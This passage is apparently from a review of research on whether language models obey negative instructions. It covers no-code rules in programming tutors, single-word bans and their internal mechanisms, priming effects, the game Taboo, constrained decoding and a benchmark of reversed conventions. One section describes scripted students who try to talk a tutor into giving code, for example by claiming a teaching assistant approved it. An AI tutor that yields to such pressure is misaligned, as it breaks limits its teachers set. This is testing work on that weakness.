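Wu and colleagues used a similar idea in a prompt. In their experiment with 297 Chinese learners of English, one group received short messages from GPT-4o while writing, and another received comments on the finished draft. For the messages, they instructed the model to use only observable events, not to infer mental states, and to ask the writer a question. Two teachers rated a sample of 191 of the messages, with a third settling disagreements, and judged 88.5% accurate and 3.1% potentially misleading. The figures for comments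 on the draft were 85.3% and 4.2%, so feedback on the process can be about as accurate as feedback on the product if it doesn't have to explain the writer's behaviour.

The teachers did not rate whether the messages obeyed the ban on inferring mental states, so the study has no violation rate for it. The prompt also asked for roughly 35 to 60 words, and all 582 messages were longer, at 64 to 96 words. In a later essay written without AI, students who had received these messages scored about two points out of 100 higher than those who had received comments on their drafts. The messages also came during the writing and more often than the draft comments, so their focus on the process may not explain the higher scores.

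## Programming tutors told not to write code

Many programming teachers are happy for a language model to discuss a student's code as long as it doesn't write any. The student learns what is wrong but still has to work out and type the correction. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, cites an experiment with about a thousand secondary-school students that supports this kind of rule. Students who practised with an ordinary chatbot did better than others during practice but worse on a later exam without it. Students who used a version of the same model that guided them instead of answering also did better during practice, and they did no worse on the exam.

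A no-code rule is also easy to check, so an unclear boundary is less likely to explain why a model would break it than why a model told to comment only on the process would judge the product.

### The first counts

In *Exploring the Responses of Large Language Models to Beginner Programmers' Help Requests*, Hellas, Koutcheme and colleagues (2023) used requests from an online Dart programming course at Aalto University in Finland. Students could ask a teacher for help when their program failed the automatic tests. The researchers took the 15 exercises with the most requests and drew ten requests at random from each. Their prompt contained the exercise, the student's program and a question written as if by the student, along with a request for suggestions on how to fix the program and the instruction "Do not include a model solution, the corrected code, or automated tests".

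They tried two OpenAI models: GPT-3.5, which then powered ChatGPT, and Codex, which specialized in code. To compare them, they first read 30 replies from each model in each of two languages.

| Model and language of the prompt | Contains code | Contains a model solution | Contains automated tests | Identifies a real problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, English | 100% | 67% | 0% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5, Finnish | 90% | 70% | 0% | 90% |
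| Codex, English | 33% | 13% | 7% | 70% |
| Codex, Finnish | 67% | 40% | 10% | 33% |

Codex seems to have obeyed the ban on code more often, but it was also worse at the task, and at least half of its replies contained duplicate or superfluous material. It often ran on into new questions and code examples. The researchers cut off each reply where it began to repeat the format of the prompt, so the table leaves out some of the code that Codex wrote.

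They then read all 150 of GPT-3.5's English replies. Code appeared in 99% of them and a model solution in 65%.

The prompt banned only corrected code, so a reply that quoted the student's own faulty line would have obeyed it. The 99% is therefore not a violation rate, although the paper discusses it as a failure to follow instructions. The 65% are clear violations. Some of the other replies probably broke the rule too, by correcting a line or two, but the researchers didn't count these separately. The true violation rate is somewhere between 65% and 99%.

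The task made the ban on writing code hard to follow. One exercise asks for a program that reads two numbers and prints their difference, and correcting a line or two of such a short program more or less amounts to giving the solution. The prompt also included a request to explain how to fix the code, which is in tension with a ban on showing the corrected version.

GPT-3.5 could explain a problem without code. One student had barely started a program to average the lengths of long jumps. The reply explained in plain English that the program still needed to store the input, stop at a negative number, and work out the average. That explanation alone would have followed the prompt, but the reply also offered "some modified code that should work", followed by a model solution. Adding the code looks more like a habit from training than an inability to help in words.

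This study, like the programming-process study, had no baseline condition. Hellas and colleagues remark that the ban on writing code had a limited effect when they were trying out prompts, but give no figures. They also found that a model was more likely to reproduce the teacher's solution if the prompt included it, so they left the solution out of the prompt.

### The CodeHelp pipeline

Liffiton, Savelka and colleagues (2023), in *CodeHelp*, took this weakness for granted and built a tool around it. They used it for 12 weeks in an introductory course that 52 students completed. It handles a question as follows:

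1. The student fills in a form with the programming language, the relevant code, any error message and a question. The software adds to the question "Please do not write any example code in your response."
2. The software puts the form into a longer prompt, which asks for an explanation of the problem and the concepts behind it. This prompt bans example code blocks and corrected versions of the student's code. It also lists any words the teacher wants to avoid, such as `sum()` in a course where students should add up a list with a loop.
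3. GPT-3.5 generates two separate answers.
4. The software scores both answers for code blocks and banned words, and keeps the better one.
5. If that answer still contains a code block, a second model, text-davinci-003, rewrites it without the code.

At the same time, another prompt checks whether the student has supplied enough information, and asks for more if not.

Liffiton and colleagues give two reasons for not relying on a single prompt. They wanted the tool to explain problems, withhold complete solutions, notice missing information and refuse questions unrelated to the course, but found that models of the time could not consistently do all of this at once. The models also seemed "strongly biased towards providing a complete solution", even when the prompt asked for something else. The text sent to GPT-3.5, counting both the student's question and the longer prompt, stated the ban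 on code five times in slightly different words, and the answers could still contain code.

Too many instructions can't be the whole explanation. The researchers first tried to use the cheaper GPT-3.5 model for the last step as well, where its only job was to remove the code from an existing answer, but they could not find a prompt that made it do this reliably. The second model succeeded in nearly all cases.

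Generating two answers helps only if the model already obeys fairly often. Suppose each answer independently has a 30% chance of containing code. Both will then contain code 9% of the time. If the chance is 99%, both will contain code 98% of the time, and the second answer is almost useless. In practice the two answers are unlikely to be independent, since a question that leads the model to write code once will probably do so again.

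Deleting the code block would have been simpler and cheaper than rewriting the answer, but the remaining text might refer to missing code or make little sense without it. A model rewriting the answer can put the important parts of the code into words. In at least 20 of Hellas and colleagues' 150 replies, the explanation and the code didn't match, which suggests another reason not to simply delete the code. In one reply, the explanation gave a possible line break as the problem, when the real problem was a wrongly capitalized function name. The code in that reply had the correct capitalization, so deleting it would have removed the only correct part.

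The paper doesn't report how often the first answers contained code, how often the second model had to step in, or how much code reached students, but one of its sample replies shows that some code did reach them. A student had written a short function to remove a character from a word, using `remove()`, which Python doesn't have for text. The reply recommended `replace()` and then gave the exact call, `word.replace(character, '')`, which is the whole correction and could be copied as is. It got through because the software looks only for code blocks, and the prompt allows short pieces of code within a sentence.

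### Rates from later studies

Later papers give many figures for code in feedback, but some don't measure violations because the prompt never banned code. For example, *Open, Small, Rigmarole* (Azaiz, Kiesler and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, on students' Java programs. The prompt asked for errors, hints for correction and suggestions on style, and didn't forbid code. The model wrote a complete program in 146 of its 165 replies (88%), including all 99 for an exercise on a simple loop. This shows how readily a model writes out the solution when asked for hints.

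The prompt in *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez, 2025) asked for an explanation of the student's program, a list of problems and, in a separate section, a corrected version. A tool could delete that section before the student saw the rest. The prompt also included three worked examples of the layout. Across five exercises, GPT-3.5 Turbo put code outside the section for the corrected version in at most 0.9% of replies, and GPT-4 Turbo did so in 2.2% to 9.6%.

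These figures are strikingly low compared with Hellas and colleagues' results for a model of the same family. It may be easier for a model to put code in the right place than to leave it out. But the worked examples may instead explain the difference, and the researchers did not test a plain ban for comparison. When 11 students judged samples of the feedback, some distrusted it because it contained no code.

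Other studies did ban code but didn't count the violations. In *Open Source Language Models Can Provide Feedback*, Koutcheme, Hellas and colleagues (2024) gave seven models the same 150 help requests and the instruction "Do not include code in your feedback". This is clearer than the 2023 prompt and would have made a good test. Counting violations would have taken little work, since GPT-4 had been "perfect" in preliminary trials at spotting unwanted content such as forbidden model solutions. They left the subject out for lack of space. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* also gives no violation rate for its no-code prompts, which were a harder test because they included the teacher's solution.

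The study with the models closest to current ones is *It's Complicated* (Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues, 2026), which compared feedback from o3-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.5 in a live web development course. It measured the length, reading level and format of more than 4,000 messages, and found that students did worse on their next attempt after longer messages. It doesn't report how many messages contained code.

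In *EduGuard*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 questions of the kind beginners ask, including some blunt demands for the answer, and labeled each with the help it allowed. On questions where a full solution was off limits, GPT-4o-mini gave away too much in 22.7% of replies and Llama 3.1 8B in 25.4%. A prompt told both models, which date from 2024, to guide students by questioning and to respect academic integrity, but the paper doesn't print the prompt's wording.

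A reply failed if it contained a complete working program, gave a final answer without reasoning, or took the student through the whole assignment step by step. A model could therefore fail without writing any code, while a short snippet was allowed. The figures measure compliance with a rule against giving solutions, so they can't be compared directly with either of the 2023 percentages.

Their own tutor, EduGuard, uses the same Llama model and brought the rate down to 9.8%. It decides what kind of help to give before it writes anything, and checks the draft before the student sees it. Without the first step, the rate was 27.0%. The comparison may overstate the improvement, because EduGuard checks its drafts for the same kind of fault that the researchers later counted. It also withheld or rewrote acceptable answers 9.7% of the time.

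Pisan's tutor, which serves two university data structures courses, has the best figures. It offers eight levels of help, from encouragement to a complete program, and allows no code on the lowest five. Ordinary software sets the highest permitted level using the student's record, not their message, so students can't talk the tutor into raising it. A filter removes solution code from replies, and a second model checks the risky ones.

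To test the tutor, Pisan scripted a set of imaginary students. One kept demanding the code, and another said that a teaching assistant had approved the request. A stronger model then judged whether each reply had stayed within the permitted level. In the first run, it judged that 54% had. About half of the apparent violations were false alarms, because the judging model hadn't seen the course materials that the tutor was citing. The corrected figure was about 77%.

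Most of the real violations were fragments of code, such as the first line of a function or a template with blanks to fill in. The filter had let them through because they were short or incomplete. Pisan made the filter stricter, and compliance rose to 96%. The filter may not account for the whole rise, because another change raised the permitted level for students who showed their faulty code, which made the limit easier to stay within. After more changes to the instructions, compliance reached 100% in the final run.

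Each run had only about two dozen exchanges, so 96% means roughly one failure. Even with no failures in 24 exchanges, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. Pisan also used the same scripts to revise the tutor and to test it, and real students will try other things. Most importantly, the 100% is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how often the underlying model, which the paper doesn't name, would have written code if nothing had been there to remove it.

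None of these results gives the rate at which a current model breaks a plain "no code" instruction. The rate is probably well below the 2023 figures, since models have become much better at following simple formatting rules, but this is a guess. Anyone with a set of student programs could measure it in an afternoon by giving them to a model with and without the instruction and searching the replies for code.

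### Why success here doesn't carry over

A no-code rule restricts the form of a reply but not its subject. In one prompt from *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*, the model must not include any code but must "Describe what is wrong, where, and what impact it has", so a reply that follows the prompt perfectly is entirely about the student's code.

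The difference is easiest to see in particular comments. The second in this table is Pisan's example, and the others are invented.

| Comment to a student whose loop runs once too often | "No code" | "No solutions" | "No comments on the code" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A code block with the corrected loop | Breaks | Breaks | Breaks |
| "You wrote less-than-or-equal where you need less-than" | Obeys | Breaks | Breaks |
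| "Look again at the condition that ends your loop" | Obeys | Obeys | Breaks |
| "Next time, run the loop before you write the part that depends on it" | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| A short test script, with advice to run it after every change | Breaks | Obeys | Obeys |

The last row shows that the rules can also differ in the other direction. A no-code filter would remove the test script, though a teacher who wanted feedback on working habits might welcome it.

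While tuning the tutor, Pisan found that it could follow the first rule and still break the second. Once it had stopped writing code, it began to name the exact bug in words, as in the second row. The filter did not catch this reply because it contained no code, but the student had only to change one symbol. Pisan had to add an instruction to point to the general area and ask one question, without naming the bug or the fix. That instruction still allows the comment in the third row, which a teacher who wanted only process feedback would reject.

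What a no-solution rule forbids also depends on the lesson. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) counts it as a leak if a tutor narrows the student's options so far that the key step is no longer the student's own. The same words would be fine in a worked solution the teacher had approved. Software that looks for code blocks can't tell these cases apart, and a judge would need to know what the teacher allowed at that point in the course.

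A model that never wrote a line of code could therefore still have strayed from the process in every one of Edwards and colleagues' outputs. Some methods for keeping code out of responses would make that problem worse. The last step of CodeHelp, for example, turns a block of code into a description of what the code should do. This keeps the model from writing the program for the student, but it adds another paragraph about the product when a teacher wanted comments only on the process.

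## Banning a single word

A ban on one word has a clear boundary and is easy to check, so it avoids most of the difficulties in the feedback studies. If a model's weights are public, researchers can also measure how likely the word was without the ban and how much the ban lowered that probability.

### Semantic pressure

In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (January 2026), the independent researcher Shailesh Rana gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, 2,500 prompts that each had one obvious one-word answer. Some asked for a fact, such as the capital of France, and others for the missing word in an idiom, such as "Spill the ___". Each prompt had two versions. One asked for a one-word answer, and the other also named the obvious word and told the model not to use it. Rana collected 16 answers to each prompt with the ban, or 40,000 in all. A later revision of the paper changed its statistics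 and weakened one of its main conclusions.

Rana measures the difficulty of a ban by its semantic pressure, P₀, which is the probability that the model would give the word if nothing forbade it. "Paris", "paris" and "Paris." are different sequences of tokens, so Rana adds up the probabilities of all such variants. When a variant takes several tokens, its probability is the product of each token's probability given the ones before it. If a model would write "Paris" 80% of the time, "Paris." 6% and "paris" 2%, the pressure is 0.88.

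The revised paper fits this curve to the results:

probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability. At a pressure of 0.1, the number in brackets is −2.67, so the predicted violation rate is about 6%. At 0.9, the number is −0.47, so the predicted rate is about 39%. The observed rates were 5% in the lowest band of pressure and 44% in the highest.

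A violation rate of 39% means the ban prevented more than half of the violations, because without it the model would have given the word nine times out of ten. At a pressure of 0.1, the ban cut the rate from 10% to 6%. The curve predicts that a ban makes the word more likely only when the pressure is below about 0.06. But this may be an artifact of the formula, which can't go below 5% however unlikely the word was to begin with.

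Pressure predicts violations less precisely than a single curve suggests. In the first version's table, 1,193 prompts had a pressure below 0.2, 916 had 0.8 or more, and only 391 fell in the three bands between. The violation rate was almost flat across those three bands, at 20% to 21%, then more than doubled in the top band. The curve Rana fitted at the time predicted a rate of about 31% at a pressure of 0.7, but the observed rate there was 21%.

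The first version also said that higher pressure causes more violations, but the experiment can't show this because Rana compared different prompts instead of varying the pressure on the same word. High-pressure prompts may also be more likely to have no acceptable alternative. For example, a model that can't say "blue" can call the noon sky "azure", but the chemical symbol for gold has no substitute.

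The one-word limit makes this worse. Rana suggests that a model forbidden to say "Paris" might answer "the city on the Seine", but that would have broken the experiment's instruction to answer in one word. The model often had to choose between breaking the ban and giving a wrong or useless answer, which makes the task a severe test of whether a model can avoid a word.

### Inside the model

Rana also compared the word's probability with and without the ban, separating the cases in which the model obeyed from those in which it failed. In the first version's figures, the ban lowered the probability in successes by an average of 22.8 percentage points, from about 30% to 8%, a drop of roughly three quarters. In failures it lowered the probability by an average of 5.2 points, from about 71% to 66%, a drop of roughly a fourteenth.

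This suppression gap is partly circular, because Rana sorted the cases by whether the banned word came out, and a word that keeps a probability of 66% usually will. In most of the failures, though, the ban had barely lowered the word's probability, which rules out the explanation that the ban usually made the word improbable and random sampling picked it anyway. The exact figures deserve some caution, since one example in that version has the ban lowering a word's probability by 92 points and leaving it at 82%, which is impossible.

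Rana looked at the model layer by layer to find where the failures and successes began to differ. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, and each one adjusts an internal representation of the text before the model produces the next token. A technique called the logit lens converts the representation after any layer into word probabilities, as though that layer were the last. In the early and middle layers, the forbidden word had almost no probability in either group. Between layers 22 and 27, its probability rose steeply in failures and much less in successes.

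In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, such as the ban, and a feed-forward network then processes the result at each position separately. In the late layers, attention mostly lowered the word's probability and the feed-forward networks raised it. At the last layer, in the first version's figures, the feed-forward network added 39 points in failures and attention took away 13, compared with 10 and 5 in successes. Attention therefore lowered the word's probability more in failures than in successes. The ban was having an effect, but the model's tendency to give the natural answer was much stronger.

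These measurements show what correlates with failure but not what causes it. To test for causes, Rana used activation patching. Rana ran the model with and without the ban, saving its internal state at each layer, then repeated the run with the ban but replaced the state at one layer with the one saved from the run without the ban. If the answer changes, the state at that layer affects it.

In the first version, Rana did this for 769 prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8. Replacing the state at any layer before 23 made the forbidden word less likely, by about 20 points at some layers. At layer 23 the effect was close to zero, and at layers 24 to 27 the replacement made the word more likely, by up to 7 points. Rana concluded that the late layers cause the violations.

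The test cannot establish that much. By the last layer, the internal state more or less determines the answer, so copying it from a run without the ban will bring back that run's answer. The late rise shows that the effect of the ban is present in the state by then, but it would be there whether or not those layers caused the problem. The early drop is harder to explain, because removing part of the ban's influence ought to make the word more likely. Perhaps a state taken from one prompt fits badly into another. Rana acknowledges that the method replaced whole states, and that replacing smaller components could locate the cause more precisely.

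### Does naming a word make a model say it?

Someone told not to think of a white bear will probably think of one. According to a popular claim, language models have the same weakness, and forbidding something by name in a prompt makes it more likely to appear in the model's output.

The first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells* seemed to confirm this. It attributed 87.5% of 504 failures to priming, meaning that naming the word in the ban had itself led the model to say it. A failure counted as priming if the model, when choosing its answer, gave more attention to the forbidden word in the instruction than to the words "do not", or if the ban had raised the word's probability. The paper advised people not to name the word they wanted to avoid.

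For the revision, Rana checked the successes as well. The attention pattern appeared in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so it can't be what makes a ban fail. One would also expect the pattern in a model that obeys, since the model needs information about which word to avoid.

The other sign of priming, a rise in the word's probability after the ban, did differ between the two groups, appearing in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. If one answer in five were a failure, for example, the ban would have raised the word's probability in about 16% of all cases. The model would still have avoided the word in two thirds of those, presumably because the word remained unlikely. These rises may not all come from naming the word. Any added sentence shifts a model's probabilities a little, some up and some down, so the fair comparison is with a prompt that bans an unrelated word.

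Naming the word in a ban usually made the model less likely to say it, so the popular claim fails as a general rule. But there is a real effect behind the claim, which Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They found that language models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. When they put the word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes, "Promotion" became more likely as the answer. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) gives a more natural example, in which a true sentence about Japan makes "Tokyo" more likely as an answer to a question about the capital of China.

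Mentioning a word can make it many times more likely and still have little effect on what the model writes. The words in Niu and colleagues' tests typically started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the mention multiplied it by 10 to 100, so most of them would still have appeared rarely. These prompts also contained no ban. A ban mentions the word, which makes it more likely, but also tells the model not to use it, which makes it less likely. If the word already had a 90% chance of appearing, the mention can't raise that much, but the instruction can lower it a great deal. The mention could outweigh the instruction for a word the model was never going to use, but there would be no reason to ban such a word.

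Much of the evidence people cite for the stronger claim lacks the right comparison, or includes it but gives mixed results. In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) wrote that mentioning a topic in the prompt makes a model more likely to bring it up "even when instructed not to". They tested this on conversations that led towards a forbidden topic, with and without the ban.

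| Model | Mentions the topic, no ban | Mentions the topic, with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Only the smallest model got worse, by three points, and even that may be an artefact of the scoring. The LLM judge looked for any direct or indirect mention of the topic, so a refusal such as "I can't answer questions about American universities" would count against the model, even though the paper's own illustration presents a similar reply as correct. A model has little reason to write such a refusal without a ban, so this scoring makes the ban look less effective than it was.

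The same problem occurs in much newer models. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a ban on a letter of the alphabet and sorts the failures by type. In 50 of GPT-5.5's 58 failures, the model refused the task as infeasible and used the letter in its explanation. The other 8 were real attempts that broke the rule. In 46 of Claude 4.7 Opus's 146 failures, the model used the letter while restating the rule. Mentioning a forbidden thing while promising to avoid it is still a mistake, but it shows that the model had registered the ban.

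*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports that nine open models become more likely to produce a word after being told not to mention it. The main measure compares the word's probability soon after the ban with its probability after the same ban and a long stretch of filler text. The word is more likely when its mention is recent, as contextual entrainment would predict, but this measure doesn't compare the ban with no ban. Several of the nine models, such as GPT-2, were also never trained to follow instructions. The effect was minimal or negative in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, one of the newest models tested.

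*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* trained simple classifiers to detect a concept in the internal states of three small models. The signal was strongest when the prompt asked for the concept, weaker when the prompt forbade it, and weakest when the prompt left it out. The study doesn't claim the full white bear effect, in which forbidding a thought makes it stronger than asking for it would.

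The model mentioned the concept in 10% of its responses when the prompt left it out, and in none when the prompt forbade it. The zero would be strong evidence against the popular claim if the count included every response. However, the paper's analyses of the bans excluded responses that named the concept, and it is unclear whether the count did too.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) helps explain how a model can represent a word internally without saying it. The researchers asked Claude models to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". Most of the models still represented the word more strongly than chance when told not to think about it, though less strongly than when told to. In the older Claude 3 models, some of this signal lasted until the final layer, just before the model produces its next token.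 In Claude Opus 4.1, it had faded to the ordinary level by then, so it had practically no effect on the text. The word was easy to leave out because the task was only to copy a sentence.

### Playing Taboo

Taboo would be nearly unplayable for a language model if naming words made the model say them, because the prompt lists the words to avoid. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani, Scalena and Nissim ran the game with 194 Italian cards and two open models, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model had to describe the target word in at most 30 words. A description complied if it avoided the target word, the forbidden words, and words that share a root with them. The researchers also ran a baseline in which the prompt didn't mention forbidden words, and two kinds of constrained decoding, in which software blocks the words as the model writes.

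| Model | No ban | Ban in the prompt | Words blocked in advance | Words blocked as they appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | 24.7% | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | 34.0% | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |

The first two columns are the ones relevant to priming. Without a ban, Gemma used a forbidden word exactly as it appeared on the card in 52.1% of its descriptions. When the prompt named the words and banned them, the rate fell to 2.6%, so any priming was far too weak to cancel the effect of the instruction.

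Gemma is smaller than the Qwen model that Rana tested, yet it broke the ban in fewer than one description in ten, while Qwen broke it in 44% of answers in the highest pressure band. The main reason is probably the task. A player who can't say "wood" when describing a carpenter can mention furniture, saws or workshops instead, but a one-word answer leaves no room for a description. The two studies also chose tokens differently. The Taboo models always took the most probable token, so a forbidden word with a 10% chance would never appear if another token was more likely. Rana sampled at random, so that word would appear about one time in ten.

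Reasoning seems to have raised gpt-oss-20b's compliance from 72.2% to 97.4%. A model that can draft a description and check it against the list should do better. People in the same study also did better when they had time to think, avoiding the forbidden words and related words in 97.5% of their descriptions, compared with 82.1% of those they gave spontaneously. But the researchers penalized repeated tokens only in the model's reasoning runs, to stop it getting stuck in loops. In common software, such a penalty also covers the tokens in the prompt, and the prompt contained the forbidden words, so the penalty may account for some of the improvement.

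### How constrained decoding works

At every step, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities. Just before the conversion, constrained decoding sets the scores of the forbidden tokens to minus infinity, so their probabilities become exactly zero and those of the remaining tokens rise in proportion. If a model would have given "Paris" a probability of 90% and "France" 4%, blocking "Paris" raises "France" to 40%. The model can't produce a forbidden token, but there is no guarantee that what it writes instead will be any good.

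Banning a word is harder than it sounds, because tokens are often pieces of words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model might build from the tokens "cat" and "atonic". Blocking "cat" also blocks every other word that begins with that token.

The first of the two methods in *Don't Say It!* can block ordinary words along with the forbidden ones. Before the model starts writing, the software blocks every token that shares its beginning with a forbidden word or its root. One card forbade the Italian exclamation "per la miseria". Because "per" and "la" are also the ordinary words for "for" and "the", the software blocked 2,171 tokens, many of them common words that the description might have needed.

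The second method lets the model finish each word and then checks it against the list. If the word is on the list, the software goes back to the start of the word, blocks its first token at that position only, and lets the model try again. Words that aren't on the list remain available. Paech and colleagues used a similar method to keep thousands of overused phrases out of a model's fiction. It suppressed 8,000 phrases without harming the writing, whereas blocking tokens outright made the text unusable at 2,000. But frequent backtracking slowed generation by between 69% and 96%.

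Compliance was only about 82% for gpt-oss-20b without reasoning, even though blocking makes it almost impossible for the model to write the forbidden words. Nearly all of the failures were descriptions that contained the target word, which the software didn't block and the prompt hadn't told the model to avoid. This happened in 17.5% of descriptions under either kind of blocking, compared with 3.1% when the prompt contained the ban and 12.9% when there was no ban. Apparently, when the most natural descriptive words were blocked, the target word was sometimes the next most likely thing to write. Such leaks are also the main reason gpt-oss-20b with reasoning did worse under blocking than with a plain instruction.

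The researchers also tried to weaken the forbidden ideas inside Gemma. They found the pattern of internal activity most closely associated with each forbidden word, then pushed the model away from those patterns as it wrote. Only 55.7% of the descriptions complied, and many switched from Italian to English, French or Spanish. This was better than no ban but much worse than telling the model which words to avoid.

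A description could obey the ban and still be poor. Eight people guessed the target word from 38.1% of the descriptions written under blocking and 23.4% of those written with only the ban in the prompt. The researchers suggest that a model given the list becomes too cautious and leaves out useful information. The human test was small, but a teacher might recognize the problem in feedback that avoids discussing the code by staying vague.

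### From a word to a subject

The idea of pressure applies fairly well to a forbidden subject, but the formula does not, because nobody can add up the probabilities of all the sentences that criticize a student's code. One could instead give a model the same prompt many times without the ban and count how often it criticizes the code. For a prompt that consists mostly of a student's program and asks for feedback, the rate would probably be close to 100%. Rana's bans failed most often when pressure was high.

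A long response also gives the model more chances to fail, as in the programming study. Even at the 6% rate that Rana's curve predicts for an unlikely word, ten independent comments would include at least one violation 46% of the time.

A response of several paragraphs has room for subjects other than the banned one. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that models handle a phrase such as "not in Europe" mainly by building up a representation of the whole phrase's meaning, and only weakly by suppressing "Europe". If bans work in a similar way, which nobody has shown, they should succeed most easily where the model has something clear to write about instead. The Taboo results fit this. Feedback on the programming process is a less favourable case, because Edwards and colleagues could think of only a few kinds of advice to give about it.

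Priming by the ban probably matters even less when the ban covers a subject than when it covers a single word. Suppose a teacher writes "do not comment on the code" above a dozen copies of a student's program. The ban adds only one mention of code to all the code in those copies. If contextual entrainment draws the model towards the program, it will act mainly through names such as `factorSum`, which occur in every copy and would remain if the teacher deleted the ban. Saying what the feedback should cover, instead of what it should leave out, might help even if the priming theory is wrong.

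Constrained decoding is the method least suited to this problem, since a list of banned programming words would also block good comments on the process. Even a better list would not be enough. Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, tested how well models cope when software blocks their preferred tokens at the start of each word. Gemma 3 12B still solved 81% of a sample of school mathematics problems by finding other words for the same reasoning. The blocking could miss numerals, which must have helped, and some other models did much worse. But the experiment shows that a capable model can often express the same content without its usual words, so such a model could surely criticize a loop without using the word "loop".

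The same experiment had the opposite result for programming. When Kamijo and colleagues blocked the models' preferred tokens as they wrote Python, almost none of the programs worked, because Python has no synonyms for keywords such as `def` and `return`. Blocking tokens might therefore enforce a rule against writing code, but it would do almost nothing to prevent comments about code.

A model can also obey the wording of a ban on a subject while writing about closely related topics. When *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* forbade any mention of self-harm, the models often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care. Those responses avoided the term, and in many settings they would be exactly what the person who wrote the ban wanted, but in others they would count as discussing self-harm.

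Castricato and colleagues ran the closest thing to a measured test of banning a subject, and the ban cut GPT-4's mentions of the forbidden topic from 33% to 13%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and the conversations were designed to lead it into the topic, sometimes by asking about it directly. In other ways the test was easier than a ban on judging a student's code. The model had a specific permitted alternative to each forbidden topic, such as Adidas in place of Nike, and the judge could usually recognize a slip by the name.

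## Restrictions that go against what training rewards

A ban is hardest to keep when the model would very probably have produced the forbidden content without it, and training may account for some of that probability. If nearly all the example responses used to fine-tune a model put advice in a list, a request for advice without a list goes against that training. A restriction can also conflict with a goal, such as writing code that works.

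### Reversing the conventions of fine-tuning

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models overcome such habits. The researchers listed the conventions shared by the example responses in widely used fine-tuning datasets, then wrote instructions that reverse them. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, in eight types. Four types require code without comments, advice without lists or paragraph breaks, answers with a set number of typos, or wrong answers to easy questions. The others change the instructions partway through, attach an unfamiliar question to a familiar puzzle, require an answer based only on a passage that contains a false statement, or list only wrong answers to choose from.

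LLM judges scored the responses. These are some of the English results, out of 100, for models that newer ones have since replaced:

| Model | Overall | Code without comments | Unconventional formatting | Deliberately wrong answers | Flawed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | 75.7 | 82.9 | 68.4 | 78.9 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 73.7 | 83.7 | 72.7 | 75.3 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 with thinking | 67.2 | 80.1 | 47.5 | 90.3 | 29.6 |
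| gpt-oss-120b | 64.6 | 85.0 | 71.7 | 32.6 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-235B with thinking | 54.2 | 79.7 | 57.9 | 58.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-235B without thinking | 40.3 | 85.4 | 21.7 | 21.9 | 34.8 |

Some habits seem much harder to overcome than others. Across all 22 models, English scores ranged from 62 to 86 for code without comments and from 16 to 73 for unconventional formatting. On these figures, a programmer who wants uncommented code will usually get it, while someone who wants ten pieces of advice in a single paragraph may not.

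However, the paper may have switched these two labels. Its overall English scores are averages over 506 questions, and they match the results only if the column for code without comments covers 41 questions and the one for formatting covers 99. The paper's description of the dataset reverses those numbers. It also puts 102 of the 506 questions in computer science, which fits 99 questions about code better than 41. With either labeling, models followed one restriction far better than the other. If the mistake is in the results, they were good at leaving out lists and bad at leaving out comments.

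A model can score low for reasons other than a trained habit. One question required exactly three sentences, with one typo in the first, two in the second and three in the third. Claude Opus 4 failed because it miscounted and put four typos in the third sentence. It wrote "colur" and "safty" as requested, so a habit of correct spelling didn't cause the failure. In another failure, the model was told to write a travel plan that was not in "a list or segmented form", and it wrote ordinary paragraphs. The judge counted paragraphs as segmented, though a reader could easily miss that the word covered them.

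The benchmark also has no baseline condition. To show that the reversal causes the trouble, Zhang and colleagues would have needed to test the same questions with conventional instructions of similar difficulty. They instead compared the models' rankings with those on the ordinary IFEval benchmark. Qwen3-235B without thinking ranked fifth on IFEval but well outside the top ten on the reversed instructions. This suggests that the two benchmarks measure partly different abilities, but their questions differ in many ways besides the reversal.

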